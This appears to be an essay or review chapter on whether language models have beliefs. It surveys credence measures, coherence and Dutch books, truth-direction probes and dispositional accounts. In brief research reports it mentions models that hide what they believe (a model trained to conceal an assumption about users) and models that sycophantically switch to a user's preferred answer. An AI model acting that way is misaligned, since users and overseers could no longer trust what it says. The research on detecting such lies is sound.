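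cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

Here cr(p) is the model's credence in p. Researchers can approximate it by using only "yes" and "no". Hofweber and colleagues leave out replies such as "I am quite sure that p" because they want to ask whether the certainty a model expresses matches its credence. If such replies helped determine the credence, the comparison would be partly circular.

### A worked example

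The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose someone asks a chatbot "Is it the case that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris?" and it assigns a probability of 0.66 to "yes", 0.10 to other ways of agreeing, 0.04 to all ways of disagreeing, and 0.20 to replies that do neither. Then as(p) is 0.76, ds(p) is 0.04, and the credence is 0.76 / 0.80, or 0.95. The table adds three related questions.

| Is it the case that... | Assent | Dissent | Credence |
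|---|---|---|---|
| the Eiffel Tower is in Paris? | 0.76 | 0.04 | 0.95 |
| Paris is the city where the Eiffel Tower stands? (paraphrase) | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.92 |
| the Eiffel Tower is not in Paris? (negation) | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| the Eiffel Tower is in France? (consequence) | 0.68 | 0.17 | 0.80 |

If the chatbot also completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris", it passes the fill-in-the-blank test. It has a belief in Fierro and colleagues' first sense too, because 0.95 is high by almost any standard.

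Whether the chatbot has a belief+ depends on the threshold. If a credence of 0.75 is enough, the chatbot believes the proposition, the paraphrase and the consequence, and doesn't believe the negation, so it passes on this small sample. If the threshold is 0.9, the chatbot believes that the tower is in Paris but not that the tower is in France, so it fails.

If a definition required credences to obey the axioms of probability, the belief would not qualify at any threshold. The probabilities of a proposition and its negation should add up to 1, but here they add up to 1.25. And if Paris is certainly in France, the tower can't be more likely to be in Paris than in France. A bettor with these credences would pay 95 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the tower is in Paris, and 30 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it is not. One of the tickets must win, so the bettor spends $1.25 to get back $1. Philosophers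 call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book.

Hofweber and colleagues would say that the chatbot has a credence of 0.95 and that its credences are not fully rational. They deliberately leave coherence out of their definition of credence, so a model can assent to a negation more strongly (0.24 here) than it dissents from the original proposition (0.04).

Another problem is that this method assigns a credence to each wording, when a credence is supposed to belong to a proposition. The paraphrase expresses the same proposition as the first question, but its credence is 0.92 instead of 0.95. Researchers could average over many wordings, but they would have to decide which to include.

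### Whether coherence norms apply to models

A toaster has no coherent beliefs, but Hofweber and colleagues call it arational rather than irrational because the norms of rationality don't apply to it. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because those norms do apply and the person violates them. The researchers argue that the norms apply to many chatbots but not to bare models.

Hofweber and colleagues start from the premise that a false belief is defective, whereas there is nothing wrong with falsely imagining that one is the head chef at a French restaurant. The function of the states inside a bare model is to predict text, so a false state that predicts text well is not defective. They conclude that these states are not beliefs, even if they represent the world. When developers train a model further and reward it for being truthful, its states acquire a new function and can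 then be beliefs.

A theorem that the philosopher James Joyce proved in 1998 gives any system that aims at truth a reason to be coherent. One can score a set of credences by counting true as 1 and false as 0, then adding up each credence's squared distance from the truth. In the invented example, credences of 0.95 that the tower is in Paris and 0.30 that it is not score about 0.093 if it is in Paris and 1.393 if it is not. Credences of 0.825 and 0.175, which add up to 1, score about 0.061 and 1.361, so they are closer to the truth wherever the tower is. Joyce showed that every incoherent set of credences has a coherent rival that is closer to the truth in every case, and that no coherent set has such a rival.

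The claim about bare models seems to be the weakest step, because Levinstein and Herrmann's comparison with evolution counts against it as much as against Shanahan's view. Hofweber and colleagues also admit that human raters reward answers they believe are true, even though those answers may be false.

Even if the norms apply, it is hard to tell whether a model is violating them. A chatbot that contradicts itself may be failing at truthfulness, or it may be accurately reproducing the contradictions in its pretraining text. In related work, Hofweber and colleagues trained a model from scratch on partly artificial text and controlled how incoherent the text was. The model's probabilities appeared to follow the degree of incoherence.

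### Whether models obey the axioms

*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) came close to testing the yes-no version of the Minimal Assent Connection on a current model, Qwen3.8-27B. The study used 160 short texts, each with three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. For example, one sentence might entail another, contradict it or do neither. The model was asked whether each label applied and, separately, whether it did not apply, which gave 480 pairs of questions. The sum of the two probabilities in a pair differed from 1 by 0.293 on average. In 196 pairs, the model leaned towards "no" on both questions.

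Li and colleagues then asked the same model to write down its probabilities. These missed by only 0.122, and the error went the other way: the model accepted both statements in 47 pairs and rejected both in 10. So the model has two sets of credences, depending on how someone reads them. Under Hofweber and colleagues' definition, the first set counts, but users see what the model writes, and it isn't clear why the less coherent set should be the model's real credences. Li and colleagues switched off the model's reasoning, so these results may not hold for models that think before answering.

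Passing tests of coherence does not show that a model has beliefs about the subject being tested. Li and colleagues note that a system could give every label a probability of one third and every negation two thirds. Its answers would be perfectly coherent but contain no information about any text. Calibration, the more usual test, measures whether statements that a model gives a probability of 0.7 are true about 70 per cent of the time. It can't replace coherence, because common ways of estimating a model's confidence can look well calibrated and still be incoherent, as Matta, Naphade and Zou report in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*.

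The results also depend on whether the model can see its earlier answers. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked three models about future events, such as whether an upcoming Spider-Man film would score at least 95 per cent on Rotten Tomatoes. When they asked related questions in separate conversations, they could usually construct a Dutch book from the answers, with violation rates above 50 per cent for almost every combination of model and axiom. The rate fell to 10 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B when they asked the questions in one conversation.

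Filbry and colleagues suggest that these models can apply the rules of probability but lack a lasting representation shared across conversations. A model that has just given a claim a probability of 0.7 can calculate that its negation should get 0.3, but this doesn't show that the model had a credence of 0.7 before anyone asked.

Newer models can do well without seeing their earlier answers. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) gave seven models short sets of records and tested a harder rule, the law of total probability, asking for each number in a separate conversation. In one item, several sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close, and the reader must judge from their track records how far to trust them. The probability that the plant will close should equal the average of the probability if a particular newspaper is careful and the probability if it is careless, weighted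 by how likely the newspaper is to be each. In this item, the correct calculation is 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 deviated from the rule by an average of only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro made larger errors, which persisted when Potash reworded the questions. All seven models mostly passed simpler checks, such as whether the probabilities of the alternatives added up to 1. Within every model, less coherent answers tended to be further from the truth, so incoherence can be a sign that an answer is unreliable even when nobody knows the right one.

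This is the best evidence that the strongest current models have coherent credences, but the records in the context supplied everything the models needed. Two strangers will also give matching answers if both work carefully from the same records. The models that Filbry and colleagues tested had to rely on their weights for a view about the future, so repeating that experiment with the newest models would better test whether they hold stable credences between conversations.

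Coherence over time is a separate matter. Bayes' theorem gives the credence one should have in a proposition after new evidence, based on the prior credence and how likely the evidence would be if the proposition were true or false. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports that larger bare models come closer to following it, which is surprising if Hofweber and colleagues are right that bare models have no reason to be coherent. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) found that how far models depart from the theorem varies with how they take in the evidence. With some methods the updates were nearly Bayesian, while with others the models seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb.

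The rules of thumb often did better on practical tasks. Chen and colleagues infer that the models' probabilities misdescribe the world, so exact calculation from them leads to worse results. Potash similarly found that when a model's direct answer differed from the figure calculated from its other answers, the calculated figure was usually no closer to the truth. These findings are consistent with Joyce's proof, which shows that some coherent set of credences would be more accurate, but not that a model can find it by calculating from its own mistakes.

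### People are incoherent too

In 1983 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman, Linda, who had been concerned with social justice as a student. Most people they asked thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. People also tend to give three or more competing possibilities probabilities that add up to more than 1. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) compared GPT-5 with a large set of human judgements. The model almost perfectly followed the rule that the probabilities of a proposition and its negation must add up to 1.

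A definition of belief that requires perfect coherence is wrong, because nobody would meet it. Most people in the Linda experiment judge probabilities incoherently, but they still have beliefs about Linda. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), which is mainly about whether stated probabilities match decisions, also allows for beliefs that are sincere but not fully consistent.

But this reply doesn't excuse every kind of incoherence. People make such errors when a question is uncertain or misleading, but hardly anyone would deny both that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and that it isn't. Qwen's yes-no probabilities were about as incoherent where the model was most confident (0.272) as where it was least confident (0.296). Li and colleagues also tested Jev, a commercial model trained to give calibrated probabilities. Its errors fell from 0.142 where it was least confident to 0.018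 where it was most confident, which is more like what we expect of a believer.

When a person's answers conflict, we can also look at what they do. Someone who gives a muddled answer about the Eiffel Tower but takes the train to Paris to see it probably believes the tower is in Paris. A definition of belief based only on answers excludes this evidence. It may be better to treat confident and coherent answers as evidence of belief than as belief itself.

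Hofweber and colleagues say that their method captures only "revealed belief" and fails for a model that answers contrary to what it believes. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot to tell everyone that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, and it does so in every wording, denies that the tower is in Paris and adds that the tower is in Italy. It passes every test in this section, whether it has come to believe the claim or is only saying it. The model that Cooney and colleagues trained to hide its assumption that every user is female shows that what a model says can differ from what it believes. To tell the two cases apart, we need other evidence, such as what the chatbot does or what its network represents, though some researchers also hold internal representations to a standard of coherence.

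## Belief as an internal representation of truth

A developer could train a chatbot to say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome without removing the information that it is in Paris. The chatbot's answers would then be a poor guide to what it believes. The representational account therefore defines a belief as something inside the system that represents a proposition as true and that the system uses accordingly.

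### Why researchers look inside

Economists can infer people's beliefs from the bets they choose, or pay them for accurate forecasts using a formula that makes honest answers the most profitable. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that neither method works on a language model, which can't receive the money and may not care about it. All of a model's behaviour is also text, which gives an observer much less evidence than a person's life does.

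Researchers can examine a model far more closely than neuroscientists can examine a brain. They can record every number in the network as it processes a sentence, change any of those numbers, see how the output changes, and start again from the same state. Herrmann and Levinstein propose looking for a mechanism that tags sentences as true or false and that the model uses to produce its output. Their reason is partly practical, because a model used to interview job applicants may give respectable reasons for its recommendations while relying on race or gender, and its answers alone would not reveal this.

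An internal tag that marks statements as true or false could help a system predict text. After the sentence "The sun orbits the Earth", a text is quite likely to call this an old misconception, while after "The Earth orbits the sun" it is more likely to turn to the other planets. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) shows how such a tag can develop in a very small network. The training data paired made-up facts, and either both facts in a pair were correct or both were random. The network therefore predicts better if it is less confident about the second fact when the first is wrong. Training produced an internal signal that separates true from false, which the network uses to adjust its confidence.

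### How a probe works

To look for a tag like this in a real model, researchers train a small classifier called a probe. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, did this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot model that processes text in 32 successive layers. Their procedure is typical:

1. They collected sentences whose truth nobody disputes, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and labelled the true ones 1 and the false ones 0.
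2. They ran each sentence through the model and recorded the vector at the final token in one layer, which is a list of 4,096 numbers. Information in this kind of model flows only forward, so no earlier token can carry information about the whole sentence.
3. The probe multiplied each number by a weight, added up the results and converted the total into a number between 0 and 1.
4. A program adjusted the probe's weights to bring its outputs closer to the labels. The language model itself did not change.
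5. They tested the probe on sentences that they had left out of its training.

The probe computes p = σ(w · h), where h is the model's vector for the sentence, w is the list of weights, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). When w · h is 3, p is 0.95; when it is 0, p is 0.5; and when it is −3, p is 0.05. Each sentence is a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, and the weights define a direction in that space. The further a sentence lies along this direction, the higher the probability the probe assigns to it being true, so researchers call it a truth direction.

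The probe's only input is the model's internal activity, not the sentence itself. Using it is like trying to tell from a brain scan whether a person accepts a claim.

A probe output of 0.95 doesn't mean the model has a credence of 0.95. Levinstein and Herrmann noted in their earlier paper, *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, that the probe's training rewards it for matching the labels and doesn't reward the model for anything. A probe with more training might output 0.99 for the same activity in the model.

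### Two early methods

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained probes on 6,084 sentences about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. They built most of the sentences from tables. For example, they used the hydrogen row to write "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", then swapped in a number from another row to make the false sentence "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". Their probes were small neural networks, which can learn more complicated patterns than a single direction. They trained each probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it couldn't succeed just by learning what true sentences about the test topic look like.

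The probes classified 71 per cent of sentences correctly for one model and 83 per cent for another, where guessing would score 50. When Azaria and Mitchell gave the weaker model a few examples and asked it whether sentences were true, it scored about 54 per cent. They concluded that a model may represent internally that a sentence it has just written is false. A model can easily write a false sentence because it writes one token at a time and can't go back. Once it has written "Pluto is the smallest", hardly any ending will make the sentence true. GPT-4 continued with "dwarf planet in our solar system", although several known dwarf planets are smaller than Pluto.

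A probe that learns from human labels may also learn human mistakes. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels by looking for a direction that gives consistent answers. For each question, such as "Are cats mammals?", they ran the model on the question followed by "Yes" and again on the question followed by "No". They subtracted the average vector for each answer, so that the probe couldn't simply detect which word came last. They then searched for a probe that minimised this penalty:

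[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}²

The first part of the penalty is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. Without the second part, a probe could avoid any penalty by assigning 0.5 to every statement. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 get a penalty of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 get 0.25. The penalty doesn't depend on whether cats are mammals. It also doesn't determine which of the two groups is the true one, so the researchers used whichever interpretation was more accurate.

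On average, these probes were right 71.2 per cent of the time, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers. Burns and colleagues also put a series of wrong answers in front of the questions to mislead the models. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, but that of its probe stayed high, at 83.8 per cent. The method seemed to have found accurate information inside the model that its answers did not reflect.

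### The negation test

None of Azaria and Mitchell's sentences contained a negation. In *Still No Lie Detector*, Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the probes for another model, LLaMA 30B, and tested them on sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, depending on the layer and the training method. It fell even when the training data included other negated sentences. The probes must have been detecting something that correlates with truth in simple affirmative sentences but not in general.

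The search for consistent answers did no better. When Levinstein and Herrmann applied it to pairs of plain sentences and their negations, the probes met the consistency conditions almost perfectly, but their answers were correct only 50 to 57 per cent of the time.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that consistency can't single out truth. For any property that some questions have and others lack, a probe's penalty is exactly zero if it gives "Yes" a probability of 1 and "No" a probability of 0 when a question has the property, and does the reverse when it doesn't. In one experiment, they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts containing film reviews. Many of the probes then sorted the reviews perfectly by the added word, and their accuracy about whether the reviews were positive fell to chance.

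They got a more worrying result when they added the opinion of a character called Alice to the reviews, such as "Alice thinks it is positive". The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. A model that predicts human writing has to represent what the people in it think. Real text will contain many people's opinions, and a probe could find one of those instead of the model's own.

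Adding negations to the training data would correct one failure, but the underlying problem is harder to fix. Researchers can train a probe only on sentences whose truth they are sure of, and such sentences have other things in common. "Paris is in France," for example, is true, widely believed and easy to check online. A probe that detects "true and widely believed" will do as well as one that detects truth, provided that the test contains no truths that few people believe. Researchers could add some of these, such as facts that contradict popular misconceptions, but most of them would still be easy to look up. Disputed or unanswered questions would distinguish truth from these other properties, and a probe would be most useful there, but nobody can supply the labels.

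### Accuracy and coherence

Herrmann and Levinstein responded to these failures by proposing four standards that an internal representation should meet to count as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

They require accuracy because a model's true beliefs should help to explain why it performs so well. A probe passes this test if it gives the right answers about matters on which the model ought to be right. Someone trying to interpret a stranger's unknown language would start in a similar way, by assuming that the stranger is right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining, before moving on to harder subjects, such as monetary policy. Accuracy alone isn't enough, because a probe that tracks whether a statement is "true and widely believed", rather than just true, would also pass.

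Current probes do well on simple facts. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported in 2023 that a probe trained on one kind of statement often works on others. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tests whether wording alone could explain this, using a classifier given only the words. After training on sentences that compare numbers, the classifier was right about translations from Spanish 49 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for Marks and Tegmark's probes on two models. The probes must be detecting something other than wording, though it could still be whether people generally believe a statement.

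Probes are less accurate when the model has to work out whether a sentence is true. The remaining probe scores in this section give the chance that a probe ranks a random true sentence above a random false one, a common measure on which guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. Poulis and colleagues used sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on sentences like this scored 0.82, but one trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on the longer lists. The researchers did not examine the models' own answers, and none of the four models had more than about 9 billion parameters, so in some cases the model may have formed no belief for the probe to find.

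The second standard, coherence, requires the representation to follow the rules of logic and probability, at least roughly, and to stay the same when only the wording changes. Herrmann and Levinstein want to measure what the model thinks about the world, which shouldn't depend on how a sentence is worded. Researchers can apply this standard without knowing the truth. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent believer shouldn't be confident both that it is even and that it is odd. The banana experiment shows why coherence isn't enough by itself.

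Newer work partly explains the failure on negations. In the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the probes that Poulis and colleagues trained on affirmative sentences scored almost 0 on negated ones, reversing true and false. They behaved as if they were detecting whether the city and the country belong together, which gives the wrong answer for "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In the middle layers, the same kind of probe classified both kinds of sentence correctly, so the network seems to incorporate "not" only after several layers. This can't fully explain Levinstein and Herrmann's result, because they concentrated on late layers of an older model.

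Probes still get worse under other changes of wording. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered true and false sentences by adding typos, negating them, translating them into French and Spanish, or putting them in the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars* ("Much to learn, you still have"). They trained new probes on the altered sentences, so unfamiliar wording could not explain poor results. For a Llama model, the probes scored at least 0.96 on the original sentences of one dataset, but got worse as the alterations made the text less probable under the model. They also got worse on questions that the model answered correctly. Some of the decline is excusable, because people also struggle with sentences full of typos. But a French translation expresses the same proposition, so a good representation of that proposition should survive translation.

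### Uniformity

Uniformity requires the same method of reading a representation to work for every subject. Without it, we couldn't use a probe trained on cities to learn what a model believes about a job applicant. Researchers test for uniformity by training a probe on some subjects and trying it on others. A representation of what most people believe might well pass this test, since people have beliefs about every subject, so uniformity isn't enough either.

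Herrmann and Levinstein admit that they chose this standard partly for convenience. A model could track truth in different ways for different subjects. They say such a model would have beliefs in some sense, but no single representation of belief.

The evidence has since improved. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.3-70B on truths by definition, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fiction and ordinary moral judgements. Probes trained on any one of these categories worked well on the others. "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" counts as true in this experiment, so whatever the probes found is broader than truth about the real world.

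The same probes failed when the model told users what they wanted to hear. Ying and colleagues first asked it science and mathematics questions and recorded its answers. They then asked again on behalf of an invented user who claimed expertise, such as a doctorate in mathematics, and had already picked an answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie. Probes trained on the five kinds of truth scored about 0.55 at detecting these lies, barely above guessing. But the model may have sincerely revised its belief, as a person might after hearing that a mathematician disagrees with them. If so, it wasn't lying and the probes had nothing to detect.

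A probe trained on all the data together, including the switched answers, did well on everything. Ying and colleagues infer that a model contains some truth directions that work everywhere and others that work only for particular subjects. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) gives this some support. It compares fourteen small models and finds that each has somewhat different directions for different categories of fact, but all arrange them in a similar way. If the arrangement is this regular, a more sophisticated probe might be able to read it, and Herrmann and Levinstein say they would accept that as uniformity.

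### When the context changes

People's beliefs are fairly stable from one hour to the next. Herrmann and Levinstein considered adding a standard for stability over time but decided to wait for better evidence. Some of that evidence is now available.

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied Google's Gemma 3 27B. They found a direction that separated right from wrong answers to yes-no questions, then told the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should answer every question incorrectly. False answers then looked true along that direction. They suspected that the direction represented which answer to give, so they trained a new probe on both ordinary and opposite-day prompts.

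The new direction also flipped, but only for some questions. Lampinen and colleagues gave the model a prewritten conversation in which it praises the spiritual power of chakras and ends by describing itself as a god. The direction then classified false answers to questions about chakras as true, and the model's own accuracy on those questions fell from 78 per cent to zero. General science questions were hardly affected. In another conversation, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the representation switched back and forth with each speaker. The representation changed much less when the model had only written a science-fiction story.

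Lampinen, Shanahan and colleagues conclude that the model is playing a role and that its underlying beliefs probably haven't changed. This seems right for the argument between the two copies, since a model that believed one side wouldn't switch whenever the other side's turn came. But then the probe measures what is true according to the model's current role, so it can't be used to determine what the model believes outside that role.

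Poulis and colleagues found that even adding "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual sentence gave a truth direction almost unrelated to the one found without it. But with such questions added, probes trained on simple arithmetic worked better on facts about cities. A model may not evaluate whether a sentence is true unless it is asked to, just as a person can read a list of claims without considering whether they are true.

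### Use

The use criterion requires the model to draw on the representation when generating text. Otherwise, a probe may have found information that has no effect on the model's behavior.

Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate the test with an imaginary example. A user tells a model that it is raining, that they don't want to get wet, and that they can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The model recommends the umbrella. Researchers then use a probe to find the model's internal representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" and shift it along the truth direction towards falsehood. If the model now recommends the newspaper, because it would give some protection, the model was probably using the representation as a belief. If it still recommends the umbrella, the probe may have found something else.

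A representation that passes need not be a belief, because models use many representations that have nothing to do with truth. If researchers change the internal representation of "people" from plural to singular, the model should predict "is" next instead of "are". That result is easy to interpret because grammar determines what should happen, but the effect of changing a belief also depends on the system's goals. If an honest adviser and a liar both stop believing that umbrellas keep people dry, their advice will change in different ways. Other researchers therefore test use through decisions, checking whether a credence they have inferred predicts what the model chooses.

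Ying and colleagues applied a test of this kind to a smaller Llama model. Pushing the model's activity along directions for particular subjects raised the odds of a correct answer over a wrong one by about 5 per cent on average, but pushing it along the general direction, the one that works best for every subject, lowered them by about 7 per cent. These effects are small, but they suggest that the model does not rely on the general direction for its answers. Ying and colleagues think this direction may be a mixture of the more specific ones. Lampinen and colleagues also found that the same intervention can have opposite effects at different points in a conversation.

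Probes are accurate on simple facts, and they handle negation if researchers choose the right layer. But no direction in these studies does well on both uniformity and use, which is currently the main difficulty in meeting the four standards.

### Tacit knowledge

Searching for a truth direction assumes that a model labels sentences as true or false, but it might store facts without labelling them. A map can show the Eiffel Tower in Paris without the word "true" written next to it. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) looks for facts stored this way, which she calls tacit knowledge, following the philosopher Martin Davies.

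A system has tacit knowledge if one internal structure causes, and so explains, a whole family of its answers. Tacit knowledge is meant to fall between explicit knowledge and merely behaving as if one followed a rule. A database has explicit knowledge, because a programmer can find the entry for the tower's location. An image classifier that correctly tells cats from dogs may only behave as if it followed a rule about ear shape. It might be using the shape of their pupils instead, and its correct answers don't reveal which.

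Suppose a model answers "Paris" to both "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to". It might have memorised each answer separately, or both answers might depend on the same internal representation. Asking more questions may not show which is true, but an intervention can. If researchers change a shared representation, all the answers about the tower's location should change together, while changing a memorised answer should affect only that one.

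Budding's evidence comes from Kevin Meng and colleagues, who in 2022 edited the model GPT-J to associate the Eiffel Tower with Rome. Such edits usually carried over to other wordings without affecting unrelated facts, as we would expect from a common factor.

Davies himself thought that neural networks couldn't have tacit knowledge. He required all inputs about the same thing to share an internal feature that sends them through the same process. A network may have no such feature, because its activity for "coffee" differs between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding replies that similar inputs need only have similar vectors. She attributes this similarity to the layer where words enter the network, but as the example of "bat" showed, vectors reflect their context only in later layers. This mistake has little effect on her argument, which depends only on the vectors being similar.

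She is cautious about the evidence. The edits sometimes failed to carry over or affected other facts, and GPT-J is an old model. Peter Hase and colleagues found that editing other parts of a network can work just as well, so Meng and colleagues' method for locating a fact may not show where the model stores it.

Budding also leaves open whether tacit knowledge is knowledge in the full sense. People follow grammar rules that they can't state and may have no concepts for, and many philosophers would not say that people believe those rules. A structure that controls every answer about the Eiffel Tower seems closer to a belief, because the model can use it in many tasks. It also meets much of the use standard, even if no one finds a truth direction.

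### Whether belief needs a representation

Many philosophers would reject the idea that we should settle what a system believes by searching for an internal representation. People successfully explained each other's behaviour by their beliefs long before anyone could see inside a brain. In decision theory, a person's credences follow from their preferences, such as which of two bets they would choose, whatever is going on in their head. On such views, a system with no internal representation of truth could still have beliefs.

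Herrmann and Levinstein accept that belief in general doesn't require such a representation. They reply that we have plenty of behaviour to study in people but little access to what happens inside them, while the reverse is true of language models. They designed their standards for that situation, and for practical purposes such as checking whether a model is honest.

In 2024, Herrmann and Levinstein could say that language models did no long-term planning and had no robust way of affecting the world, which left little behaviour to judge them by. That is a good reason to look inside models for beliefs, but it doesn't show what a belief is. It is also less persuasive now that agents work for hours on tasks with many steps, which gives an observer much more behaviour to study. Herrmann and Levinstein add that if no representation in a model meets their standards, it would probably not be very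 useful to say that the model has beliefs. But the claim that an agent believes the Eiffel Tower is in Paris is useful for predicting which city it will book a hotel in, whether or not anyone has found a truth direction in its network.

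## Belief as a disposition to act as if something is true

On the dispositional account, to believe something is to be inclined to act and react as if it were true, across a wide range of situations. For example, an agent that books a hotel in Paris for someone who wants to see the Eiffel Tower acts as someone who believed the tower was in Paris would. A disposition can exist without ever being triggered. A glass is fragile even if nobody drops it, and someone can believe all afternoon that there is beer in the fridge without going near the kitchen.

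### Three kinds of disposition

The beer is an example of the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who has defended a version of this account since 2002. In a blog post, *How We Will Decide that Large Language Models Have Beliefs* (2023), he describes three kinds of disposition that make up a belief:

- Behavioural dispositions, such as going to the fridge when one wants a beer, or saying yes when someone asks if there is any.
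- Cognitive dispositions, such as concluding that there is beer within ten feet of Jennifer on learning that she is in the kitchen.
- Conscious dispositions (he calls them phenomenal), such as feeling surprised on opening the fridge and finding no beer.

Nobody could list all the dispositions involved in any belief, and each one has exceptions. In a later article, *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, Schwitzgebel gives the example of the belief that plaid dungarees are hideous. Someone who believes this will normally refuse to wear them and say what she thinks of them. But she may keep quiet in front of a sensitive friend who has just bought a pair, or wear some to repel an unwanted suitor. People familiar with the belief can work out such cases as they come up, and Schwitzgebel thinks the unusual cases are as much a part of the belief as the ordinary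 ones.

He compares beliefs to personality traits. An extravert's brain makes her outgoing, but being an extravert consists in being outgoing, so a creature with a very different brain and the same tendencies would be just as extraverted. He calls his view superficialism because only the surface counts, which for him includes conscious experience but not neurons or the low-level organisation of the mind. If he is right, a truth direction in a network might help explain why a model acts as though the Eiffel Tower were in Paris, but it would not be the model's belief.

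### Why the inside might not matter

In his first argument, Schwitzgebel imagines an alien that sees an advertisement for plaid dungarees on our internet. It recoils, exclaims in its own language, thinks less of anyone who wears them, and would never buy a pair except as a joke. Its internal workings are as different from ours as they could be, yet most people would say it believes that the dungarees are hideous. He then imagines a creature with our internal workings but no tendency to avoid the dungarees, criticise them or feel anything about them. Most people would say this creature lacks the belief.

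The second case is only a minor problem for the representational account, since Herrmann and Levinstein also require a system to use its representation, and this creature doesn't. The alien is a bigger problem for them. They could answer that it must represent the dungarees as hideous in some form we wouldn't recognise, but then requiring a representation seems to add little to saying that something inside the alien produces the right behaviour.

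Schwitzgebel's second argument is practical. Suppose we decided that only creatures with our architecture have beliefs, and invented the word "schmelief" for the equivalent state in creatures that act, think and feel the same way but work differently inside. Trina believes that plaid dungarees are hideous, and Jordan schmelieves it. Anyone buying a birthday present for either of them would want a word for what the two have in common, as would anyone who had just met Jordan and didn't know how Jordan worked inside. Schwitzgebel suggests "lululieve". Everyone would soon use that word, and he concludes that it means what people meant by "believe" all along, or should have meant.

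This argument is persuasive about birthday presents. But a developer who suspects a chatbot of hiding something has seen only some of its behaviour and worries about the rest, so she has good reason to care what is inside it. Schwitzgebel can accept this, because he allows that architecture matters insofar as it supports the dispositions. For him, a probe is a way to guess at behaviour that nobody has seen yet.

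Some philosophers object that a scientific account of belief should describe the underlying mechanism. Schwitzgebel replies that such an account would be a science only of human beings, or of mammals. It would also settle the question of AI belief too easily, by ruling out any system built differently from us regardless of its other properties.

### Belief with an asterisk

Language models have an obvious difficulty with the third kind of disposition. In 2023 Schwitzgebel presumed that they were not conscious, and he doubted that anyone would solve the problem of consciousness soon. He therefore proposed a new concept, belief*, which leaves conscious experience out. In the later version, a language model has a belief* in a proposition if it meets five conditions:

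- It consistently affirms the proposition, in one wording or another, when asked directly.
- It frequently affirms it when the proposition is relevant to something else it is writing.
- It rarely denies the proposition, professes ignorance of it, or denies what plainly follows from it.
- When the proposition and its other beliefs* plainly imply something that matters to what it is writing, it commonly draws the conclusion.
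- These tendencies are fairly stable unless it meets new evidence against the proposition.

The conditions resemble those for Fierro and colleagues' belief+, but words like "commonly" and "rarely" make them much less demanding, so nobody has to believe every theorem of mathematics to have a belief*. These words also make the conditions vague, which Schwitzgebel regards as a virtue because our concepts of personality traits and human beliefs are vague too. He recommends ascribing a belief* whenever the ascription is good enough for the purpose at hand.

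In November 2023 Schwitzgebel tried the idea out on GPT-4. When he suggested that Nice was the capital of France, the model contradicted him. It also recommended destinations other than Paris to a tourist who wanted to avoid the capital. He then asked which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. The answer is cobalt, but GPT-4 first said iron and then switched without explanation to technetium. He concluded that GPT-4 perhaps had a belief* about the capital of France and had none about cobalt. In March 2025 he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet the same question about manganese, and it sometimes answered correctly. In one reply it first said iron, then listed the elements in order and changed its answer to cobalt.

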